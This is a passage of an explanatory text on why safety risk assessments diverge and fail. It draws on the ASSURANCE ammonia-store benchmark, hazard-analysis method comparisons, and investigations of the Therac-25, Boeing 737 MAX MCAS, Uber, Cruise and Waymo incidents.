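| Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority number | Priority number if severity rises by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 |

The first failure is frequent and fairly minor, while the second is rare and serious. One extra point of severity adds 64 to the first and 24 to the second, because the increase depends on the other two scores. A hospital has no reason to think that a slightly worse injury matters more by exactly that amount when the failure is frequent.

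The tie also depends on the arbitrary choice of numbers for the severity grades. Suppose the hospital keeps the ten grades in the same order but numbers them 11 to 20. The minor failure's priority number becomes 13 × 8 × 8 = 832 and the serious failure's becomes 18 × 3 × 8 = 432, so the minor failure comes first. If the hospital instead numbers the grades 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the priority numbers become 256 and 3,072, and the serious failure comes first. All three numberings contain the same information about severity.

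The earlier calculation for missing doses, 1/500 × 1/4, does not have this flaw, because both figures are rates. A doctor who misses one omission in four misses five times as large a share as one who misses one in 20. Hospitals could replace the likelihood scores with measured rates, but Shebl and colleagues consider it impractical to collect data on every failure a team lists. They would keep the discussion among staff, which they found useful, and give the numbers much less weight.

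They also compared the scores with the incident reports, but this evidence is weaker. The groups expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The two sets of likelihoods had a high correlation of 0.77, but it was not statistically significant. A correlation that high can fall short of significance only when there are very few pairs to compare, so the result is little evidence that the groups' scores were unrelated to experience.

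### Seven teams and an ammonia store

A much larger experiment, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 with funding from the European Commission. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* how seven teams assessed the same ammonia store. The teams came from organisations that did risk assessments professionally, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the Dutch research institute TNO and the University of Bologna.

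The store was real and supplied a fertiliser factory. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline. Escaping ammonia can form a poisonous cloud, so the teams had to estimate how often an accident might happen and how far the gas could spread. The organisers invented the plant's surroundings, including a town and a stadium, to keep it anonymous.

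Each team began by listing possible accidents in its usual way. In *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues write that no two teams used exactly the same method, and each selected some accidents the others had not. To compare the later steps, the teams agreed on 11 reference accidents. Six teams estimated how many times a year these would happen, though two did not cover all 11. The seventh team counted how many independent things would have to go wrong.

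For some accidents, the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. Five teams gave estimates for one of these accidents, a complete break in a 10-inch pipe, and much of their disagreement can be traced using their data.

### The 10-inch pipe

Most of the teams' estimates for pipes rest on a simple product:

breaks per year = breaks per metre per year × length in metres × share of the year in use

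Lauridsen and colleagues identify the teams only by number. For Team 4 and Team 5, the calculation was approximately

Team 4: (1.0 × 10⁻⁷) × 100 × (20 / 8,760) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸

Team 5: (8.8 × 10⁻⁸) × 800 × 1 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵

Team 4 therefore expected a break about once in 50 million years, and Team 5 about once in 14,000 years. Dividing each of Team 5's inputs by Team 4's shows where the gap comes from.

| Input | Team 4 | Team 5 | Team 5 divided by Team 4 |
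|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use a year | 20 | 8,760 | 438 |
| Length of pipe | 100 m | 800 m | 8 |
| Breaks per metre per year | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.88 |
| All three multiplied | | | about 3,080 |

On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the difference in hours accounts for about three quarters of the gap and the difference in pipe length for about a quarter. The difference in base rate narrows the gap slightly. The teams nearly agreed on how often a metre of such pipe breaks, which takes specialist data to estimate. They disagreed mainly about facts that plant staff could have given them.

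The experiment made this kind of disagreement more likely because the teams visited the plant only once and had to send their questions through the organisers. Lauridsen and colleagues accept that a normal risk analysis involves more contact with the staff, so two ordinary assessments of this pipe would probably differ less.

But whether the hours of use matter also depends on how failure is defined. If the failure is a release of ammonia, the 20 hours in which ammonia flows through the pipe matter a great deal. An analyst who defines failure as a broken pipe has no obvious reason to count only those hours, since an idle pipe can still corrode or crack. The reference accident was a "full section rupture", which could mean either.

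The risk estimate for a model that drafts prescriptions also depends on assumptions about use, as the pipe's estimate depended on its length and hours. In the earlier example, the model omitted the larger first dose in 1 of every 500 drafts. Suppose 1 in 25 drafts is for a course that needs such a dose, and the model omits it in 1 of every 20 of those drafts. A second team could agree with the 1 in 20 but assume that only 1 in 250 drafts is for such a course. It would then estimate 5 harmful omissions per 100,000 prescriptions instead of 50. Adding the 5 wrong doses would put its total exactly at the hospital's limit of 10, even though the teams agree about how the model behaves.

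The base rate would probably be harder to estimate for the model than it was for the pipe. Pipe analysts can look up failure rates in handbooks, and the teams' figures may have been similar partly because they used the same sources. A hospital assessing new software has no comparable reference.

### What common assumptions removed

The organisers then repeated part of the exercise with fixed inputs. For the 10-inch pipe, every team had to assume a length of 10 metres and 8,000 hours of use a year. Team 4's estimate became 9 × 10⁻⁷ and Team 5's became 8 × 10⁻⁷, where before they had differed by a factor of about 3,000. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the reference accidents, before and after the change.

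| Accident | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| 20-inch pipe breaks | 100 | 15 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences were mostly a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck's unloading arm. That range fits the pipes but understates the differences for some other accidents. The spread for the truck's tank grew about twentyfold because Team 5 raised its estimate from 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

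Some of the agreement about the 10-inch pipe may also have come from dropping a cause of failure. Team 3 gave the highest original estimate, 4 × 10⁻⁴, although it had already assumed a length of only 10 metres. Nearly all of that figure came from blows to the pipe from outside. Its new estimate, 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, is almost exactly five times the product of its base rate, the length and the share of the year in use. Some teams multiplied general failure data by a correction factor for conditions such as vibration and corrosion, and a factor of five would explain the whole new estimate without any contribution from outside blows. Team 3 therefore seems to have moved closer to the others partly by leaving those blows out.

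Team 3 kept such causes when it assessed the truck's unloading arm. It considered four causes of the accident: the arm breaks, the truck moves while still connected, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. General failure data existed only for the first, so the team used its own judgement for the other three, and these made up most of the total. Its estimate was 2.1 × 10⁻³ a year, or about once in 480 years. The lowest estimate was once in nearly 7 million years.

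Lauridsen and colleagues call Team 3's figure exceptionally pessimistic and note that without it the range would be much like that of the other accidents. The remaining estimates lie within a factor of 40 of each other, but whether they are closer to the truth depends on what the general data cover. If the data include trucks that drove off while connected, Team 3 may have counted this cause twice or guessed too high. If the data include only broken arms, the other teams may have agreed because they gave little or no weight to causes for which they had no data. Comparing the teams' estimates cannot show which are closer to the truth without a count of real accidents.

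### What counts as a catastrophic rupture

The teams also interpreted the same reference accident differently. One such accident was the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, which had a steel wall inside a concrete one. Some teams took this to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the steel failed but the concrete held, so that gas escaped only through the damaged roof. One team assumed a hole covering 40 per cent of the roof.

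These are different events with different consequences. The teams calculated how far away the gas would still be concentrated enough to kill about 1 per cent of people exposed to it for half an hour. For this accident, in calm weather, the answers ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the definition. They rated the importance of 12 sources of uncertainty in the final risk, and only the definition of the scenario got five stars. Failure rates for pressurised tanks and loading arms got four.

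A clear definition would not have removed every large difference between the teams. They largely understood what it meant for a ship's tank to break and spill ammonia onto water, but they did not know how much would dissolve. Their assumptions about the share that would evaporate ranged from 8 to 60 per cent, and in calm weather their danger distances ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Better experiments could narrow that range, whereas narrowing the range for the refrigerated tank mainly required more precise wording.

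In a later exercise, teams also disagreed about where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, by Ham, Marangon and colleagues, describes how nine organisations assessed an imaginary hydrogen filling station near homes and a school. Two of them used a risk matrix, a grid that assigns each accident a colour according to its likelihood and severity. The University of Pisa placed more than 20 accidents in the red area. GexCon, a Norwegian company, placed all of its accidents in the green area, which meant the station needed no further safety measures.

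The two teams had divided the axes of their grids very differently, so an accident could be green on one grid and red on the other even if both teams expected the same thing to happen. Ham and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the difference between the grids. A local official who received only one of them would have no way to notice the problem.

The organisers then specified four leaks in detail, including the size of the hole. For a leak inside the compressor building, the analysts' estimates of how much hydrogen escaped were fairly close, but their calculated explosion pressures ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar. The description did not specify how the building would respond to an explosion, and the pressures probably differed because some analysts assumed the walls would give way early and others assumed they would hold.

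### Where the teams agreed

ASSURANCE also produced evidence in favour of risk assessment. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, all seven teams identified the most important hazards at the ammonia store, despite their different methods. The six teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed on which of the reference accidents were more likely. In the first round, four of them ranked the accident involving the ship's unloading arm as the most likely, and all six placed the bursting of a truck's tank among the least likely. After they adopted the common assumptions, all six ranked the unloading arm first.

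For many purposes, it is enough to rank the risks correctly. A plant manager with money for one improvement needs to know which accident is most likely and how bad it would be, and estimates that are all 100 times too high still rank the accidents correctly. The hospital's assessors could learn that missing doses are more common than wrong ones without knowing either rate exactly.

The other teams agreed on which accidents were more likely, but the team that counted barriers ranked them in almost the reverse order. It put the bursting of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, because one or two failures would be enough to cause it, and an accident involving the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, because that would take four. Counting barriers ignores how often each one fails, and four weak barriers can give less protection than one strong one.

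The finding that every team identified the important hazards relies on the teams' own judgment of importance, so a serious hazard that all seven had overlooked would not have counted against them. The two hospital groups' analyses would also have looked complete if nobody had checked the incident reports. Lauridsen and colleagues warn in a footnote that their finding applies to the calculated risk and would be misleading if applied to accident prevention, because methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and the measures that could prevent them.

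Applying a limit on risk also requires accurate estimates, not just a correct ranking. Planners in some countries use calculated risk to decide how close to a plant people may live. Five ASSURANCE teams produced maps that could be compared, showing where a person permanently present would face at least a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of dying in an accident at the store. Converted into circles, these areas had radii from 125 to 1,310 metres. For a chance of at least 1 in a million, the range was narrower, from 820 to 1,676 metres.

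All the teams that calculated the risk to the whole population found that the store exceeded the Dutch limit. But the organisers had placed an unrealistically dense population near the plant to make differences between the teams easier to see. At a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the limit allowed an accident affecting 10 people, and the teams' results ranged from 20 to 2,000. With fewer people nearby, the teams might have disagreed about whether the plant met the limit.

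### Error ranges that were too narrow

When a team reports a range instead of a single figure, the range often doesn't include what another competent team would have found. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an early European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, which Amendola described in 1986. Each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates.

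The pipe example shows how this can happen. If Team 4 had allowed for its base rate being wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, its range would have run from about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, which looks very cautious. Team 5's estimate would still have been some 350 times higher than the top of that range, because the range would have included no uncertainty about the length or the hours of use. The interval for the hospital's wrong doses had the same weakness.

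European researchers have known about such differences for decades. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four exercises on nuclear plants that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised. They covered system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and the modelling of whole accidents. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the exercise on common-cause failures, in which ten teams studied the auxiliary water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany.

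The Joint Research Centre then organised a similar exercise for chemical plants, which ran from 1988 to 1990 with 11 teams. The plant was again an ammonia store, with a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) recall in *ASSURANCE* that the final results differed very widely but that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. ASSURANCE therefore compared the teams after every stage and fixed some of their inputs. Its teams still differed widely a decade later, so knowing about the problem does not seem to have solved it.

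### Comparing methods instead of teams

If different teams produce different lists, a better method might make the lists more alike or help the teams find more. There is little evidence that STPA does this better than FMEA. Sulaman (2017) compared an FMEA and an STPA of the same forward collision avoidance system and found that they gave similar results. The totals were also close in Rismani and colleagues' comparison on image generators, but a comparison on a single system can't show how the methods compare in general.

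A controlled experiment can more clearly separate the effect of the method from that of the system. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used fault trees, FMEA and STPA to derive software safety requirements for train doors, an aircraft collision avoidance system and anti-lock brakes. Because the experiment covered three systems, a difference between methods is less likely to be due to the peculiarities of one system. But the students had limited training in each method, and experienced engineers may use the same methods quite differently. A longer list of requirements is also not necessarily better, since one requirement that every course must include its first dose would matter more to the hospital than ten about the screen layout.

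Another difficulty is that researchers who compare their own new method with an older one know what the new one is supposed to find. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that also covers how developers build a learned component and how its parts work. In the comparison, STPA identified only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA did, but DeepSTPA took more time and was more complex. The result is plausible, since an analyst who examines more control actions will usually find more ways for them to be unsafe, but the people who made the comparison had also designed DeepSTPA.

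In *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method*, two teams independently analysed the same concept for an autonomous ship, so neither could borrow from the other's list. One team used an extended form of STPA, and the other used a method that looks for uncontrolled flows of energy and information. Because only one team used each method, any differences between the lists could come from either the methods or the people.

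In the hospital study, two groups used the same method on the same drugs, and four fifths of the failures they found appeared on only one group's list. If one group had used STPA instead, a reader could easily have credited the method with all the failures that only that group found. A fair comparison would need several teams for each method, so that researchers could check whether lists made with different methods differ more than lists made with the same one.

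Even then, the experiment would show only which method produces longer or more consistent lists. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests a more demanding test that compares the causes analysts identified with the hazards people reported over the system's lifetime. Shebl and colleagues did this on a small scale, using incidents from before the analysis, and found the omitted doses that neither group had listed. For a new AI system, the hospital would have to wait for incidents to happen and for people to report them.

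## Accident investigations: assumptions that turned out false

The incident reports in the hospital study showed that staff had omitted doses, but not why two groups of professionals had failed to list this possibility. Investigators of major accidents usually have more evidence, because they can compare the safety analysis with a detailed record of what happened. In the cases that follow, the people responsible had usually thought of the general kind of event that later caused harm, but had assumed something false about it, such as what a pilot would do.

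Two of the examples, a radiotherapy machine and an airliner, come from conventional engineering. The other three are driverless cars, which rely partly on learned components, although what the software had learned was not always the main problem.

### A fault tree without software errors

The Therac-25 treated tumours with beams of electrons or X-rays. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software in the Therac-25 and left out some of this hardware.

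AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety with a fault tree in March 1983. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced the number of programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They counted computer errors caused by faulty hardware or by random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion, and selecting the wrong mode a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either figure.

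Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, some of them fatal. An important cause was a race condition, a programming error in which the result depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks happen to run. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose, the manufacturer, AECL, replied in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible. A machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed one patient in March and another in April.

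The risk table had no row for the hospital's missing first dose. AECL's fault tree had a box for the wrong energy, but the probability in it covered only some of the possible causes. A reviewer looking for missing events could have seen that this one was included and not checked its probability.

After the accidents, AECL redid its analysis and included software failures, at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the original 10⁻¹¹ was also a rate per hour, and each of AECL's 11 installed machines ran for 2,000 hours a year, the machines would have selected the wrong energy about once in 4.5 million years. At the new rate, they would have done so about twice a year.

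The new rate had little more basis than the old one. AECL used it for every kind of software failure, which *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* likens to using one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. AECL's own analysts noted that the results depended on the rate they chose. But the most important repairs did not depend on that rate. AECL added interlocks that worked independently of the computer. It also added a circuit that could protect patients from undiscovered programming errors because, as Leveson and Turner explain, it stopped the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too high.

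The Therac-20's software had related errors, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries, and nobody recognised the errors until after the Therac-25 accidents. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, both machines had software faults, but those in the Therac-20 did not lead to a failure that reached the patient.

Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits and regulators' files, and had to infer much about how AECL developed its software. They could still compare the fault tree's stated assumptions with the accidents. The lesson about independent hardware has not been fully adopted. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

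### The pilots in the hazard assessment

An assumption about people can make a risk seem lower before anyone calculates it. Airliner manufacturers begin a safety assessment by classifying each failure by how badly it would affect the flight. The class determines how rare the failure has to be and how thoroughly they must analyse it. The table shows the limits commonly used in the industry for three classes. A fourth class, "minor", ranks below them.

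| Class | Effect on the flight | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control, less redundancy or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

For a catastrophic failure, the manufacturer must also show that no single fault can cause it.

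The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. It was conventional software with fixed rules, and a high reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle sensors could activate it. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews Boeing's analysis of this function. Boeing had considered the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not and pushing the nose down as far as it could, and had classified it as "major".

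That choice depended on how Boeing expected the pilots to respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the problem from the movement of a wheel beside them, the change in the flight path or the heavier controls. They would then correct it immediately, without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a procedure they had memorised. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

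Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. Boeing moved the simulated tail surface that controls the nose as MCAS would, and watched how the pilots responded. It wanted to test their response whatever the cause, so it did not simulate any of the faults that could activate MCAS.

On a real flight, the cause of an MCAS activation matters because a faulty angle sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may be about to stall. The fault also makes the speed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit, which triggers further alerts. Pilots with a faulty sensor would therefore have to work out which of several problems to deal with first, whereas the pilots in the simulator had only one.

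In October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than its counterpart. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019 a similar fault on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 led to the deaths of 157 people. The flight data suggest that this crew used the cutout switches, as the procedure required, but that the aircraft was still out of balance and the switches were later turned back on.

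A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same sensor fault the day before it crashed, and landed safely. The NTSB compared that flight with the two that crashed and found that the pilots responded differently on each, and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. The fault therefore did not always cause a crash, but pilots could not be relied on to prevent one.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a faulty sensor activates MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, the highest rate allowed for a major failure. If one crew in ten then loses control, there is a crash every million hours, which is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To stay within that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could lose control. Boeing had classified the failure partly on the basis of how it expected pilots to respond. Unlike the hospital's table, which had a column for how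 often the doctor missed an error, Boeing's later calculation did not include the chance that pilots would respond badly.

A higher hazard class would also have changed the design, because a function that could crash the aircraft after one sensor failed would have broken the rule against single faults. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reassess such hazards, taking into account all the alarms that might accompany them, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB's findings on the crashes drew on preliminary reports, but its finding of a gap in the simulator tests did not depend on them.

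### A pedestrian with no history

Uber expected the driverless cars it was testing in Tempe, Arizona, to make mistakes, and relied on an employee in the driver's seat to notice hazards and take over in time. The software's design also assumed that people cross the road at crossings, so it did not account for a pedestrian intending to cross elsewhere. It could still predict that person's path from their recent movements, but only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.

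On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records how the software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
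| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

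Every time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate that she was moving sideways, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When the classification stayed the same for long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. She was crossing the road the whole time, but neither prediction placed her in the car's path until the last moments.

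The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had worried about sudden braking for nonexistent hazards, so its engineers had programmed a one-second delay in which the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. They had also limited how hard the car could brake, and had decided that it should brake at that limit only if this could prevent a collision. When the delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began a plan to slow down gradually. It hit Herzberg at about 63 kilometres an hour.

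An analyst would have had trouble finding a broken part. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software discarded her tracking history and delayed the brakes because it was designed to. Its constantly changing classification of her was the most obvious weakness, but the NTSB regarded classification errors as normal in a system still under development. Even the label "bicycle" was not clearly wrong, because she was pushing one. These weaknesses in the design are faults in Avižienis and colleagues' terms and insufficiencies in the terms of ISO 21448.

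The role of machine learning in the crash is difficult to isolate. The NTSB says automated driving relies on machine learning, which introduces errors that developers have to expect. But discarding the pedestrian's history, the treatment of pedestrians away from crossings and the braking delay were design choices. A more accurate learned classifier might have prevented the crash, but so might keeping an object's history when its class changed, as Uber's system later did.

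The operator did not take over because she was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. Uber had removed another possible check less than five months before the crash by cutting the crew of its test cars from two people to one, according to the business magazine Fortune (2019).

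The employee's habit of looking away fits research the NTSB cites, which found that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as its failures become rarer. An assessor who assumes the operator will always catch the same share of errors will therefore overestimate the benefit of better software. The hospital's figure of 5 harmful errors per 100,000 prescriptions was based on a doctor missing 1 wrong dose in 20. If the supplier halved the number of wrong doses but the doctor became complacent and missed 1 in 3, the figure would rise to about 17.

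Uber could also have kept another safeguard, the Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the braking turned on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in physical tests by a British research centre, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

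A corrected analysis would assume that people cross the road anywhere and that operators sometimes look away for several seconds. The risk would then depend on the car's own ability to brake for a pedestrian, which Uber had deliberately limited.

### Pulling over after a collision

The driverless cars of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had no operator on board. After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says this manoeuvre was meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption. The industry calls the stable stop at the end a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite its name, the condition need not carry the lowest possible risk.

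Choosing the right response depended on the software classifying the collision correctly. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, and the planned response to a side impact was to pull over. So about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again and dragged her about six metres.

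The car could have continued for up to 30 metres, according to a law firm's report for Cruise that Koopman cites. It stopped early because it detected a slipping wheel, not because it had recognised a person. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of one of its cameras throughout. Staff at a remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving.

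A consultant's technical report for Cruise identified no hardware or software failure. As at Tempe, the car largely did what its designers had planned for the situation they thought it was in. Koopman does identify an earlier contribution from a machine-learning model, which predicted that the pedestrian would have left the car's lane by the time it arrived. The car therefore accelerated towards the crossing while she was still in the lane. She did leave in time, but the car was travelling faster as a result when the other driver knocked her back into its path. The decision to pull over after a collision seems to have been programmed more conventionally, since Cruise describes it as a planned response to the type of impact.

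Correcting the assumption reverses the conclusion about the manoeuvre, because pulling over is more dangerous than staying still if somebody may be under the car. Cruise changed its software accordingly and reported that the new version would have stayed still in the same circumstances.

Cruise also estimated that this problem could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its chief executive had called the crash an "extremely rare event", but if each of the 950 recalled systems drove 50,000 miles a year, there would be between one such collision every two years and almost five a year.

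The estimate also depends on how analysts describe the event. Some Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", and it does sound very unlikely that another driver would hit a pedestrian and throw her in front of a particular car. The broader scenario of a person being under the car after a collision is less unusual and calls for the same response. Analysts can make almost any accident seem too rare to consider by describing it in too much detail.

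Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic in earlier incidents may have influenced the design. If so, defining failure as blocking the road would have made moving off quickly look like a success. Koopman could not confirm this from the two published reports, both commissioned by Cruise. One was heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible.

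### When many cars ask for help at once

Two years later, driverless cars run by Waymo, San Francisco's dominant robotaxi operator, had the opposite problem and stopped when they should have moved. They were supposed to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car could also send a request to a remote centre for a person to confirm that it was making the safest choice. IoT Insider, a trade publication, reported that Waymo had designed this process during its early deployment, when its small fleet would have sent few requests.

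On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 electricity customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. But the cars' requests for confirmation arrived in a burst, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

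During such a burst, a queue can grow very quickly once requests exceed the staff's capacity. Suppose ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. If the cars normally send two a minute, there is almost no wait. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, 100 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next to ask will wait five minutes, perhaps at a junction. An assessor who looked only at the yearly average number of requests would conclude that ten people were more than enough.

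The requests had a common cause, so treating them as independent would have made a burst of this size seem almost impossible. The blocked roads also made the cars depend on one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that staff might have to free cars in a particular order. This is difficult if the company manages each car separately.

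Whether the cars failed depends on whether an assessor looks at each car or the whole service. A car that stops and requests help in an uncertain situation is working as designed, and 7,000 successful crossings is an impressive count. But the service had failed for a driver stuck behind a row of stationary robotaxis. The weak point was the capacity of the people answering requests, so a test of one car at one dark junction could have missed the problem, even with a perfect learned driving system.

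A corrected analysis would treat a citywide power cut as a single event that affects the whole fleet, and would estimate how many requests it could produce at once. Waymo's response was consistent with this approach. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company told its cars to pull over so that they could return to their depots in waves, and later began an update to give them more information about regional power cuts. The evidence for this case is weaker than for the crashes because much of it comes from Waymo rather than an official investigation.

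Events that affect many cars at once have continued to cause trouble. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, also reported that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Nobody was hurt. The traffic was much easier to predict than a power cut because the date of the fireworks was known in advance.

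By November Waymo was planning for at least some events of this kind. It tracked a storm approaching the Bay Area, reduced the number of cars on the road and then suspended the service, as The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down.

Other problems in 2026 were unrelated to the number of remote staff. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). More staff at the remote centre would not help when a car drives into a construction site without requesting remote assistance.

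### How far the cases can be trusted

It is easy to see which assumption mattered after an accident, so a fairer test is whether anybody had questioned it beforehand. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for extra hardware interlocks and software changes on the Therac-25, and four of the six overdoses came after that. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and some had encountered them, so the company knew about a hazard its software did not allow for. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found the methods for judging human error in safety assessments unsatisfactory. Cruise's mistake was harder to foresee, at least in detail.

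Investigators also tend to find several causes, so correcting one assumption might not have prevented a crash. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Herzberg's decision to cross there and weak state oversight as contributing factors. Investigators have also found several causes in later crashes involving partial automation. In Philadelphia, for example, the NTSB found that a Ford driver who did not respond to stopped vehicles had probably relied too much on the automation, but was also impaired and speeding.

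A more serious limit is that investigators study accidents, and these five are well known because they went badly. A safety assessment may contain hundreds of assumptions, and an investigator who finds the false one has little reason to count those that held. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, most of which never had an accident like these. The cases therefore can't show what share of assumptions are false, or how often a false one leads to harm.

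Two crashes are too few to measure how often pilots lose control after a faulty sensor activates MCAS, but they are enough to reject the assumption that pilots almost never do. If only one crew in 10,000 lost control, it would take about 20,000 such events, on average, to produce two crashes. The 737 MAX had been in service for less than two years, and it is hard to believe that crews had handled that many without anyone noticing.

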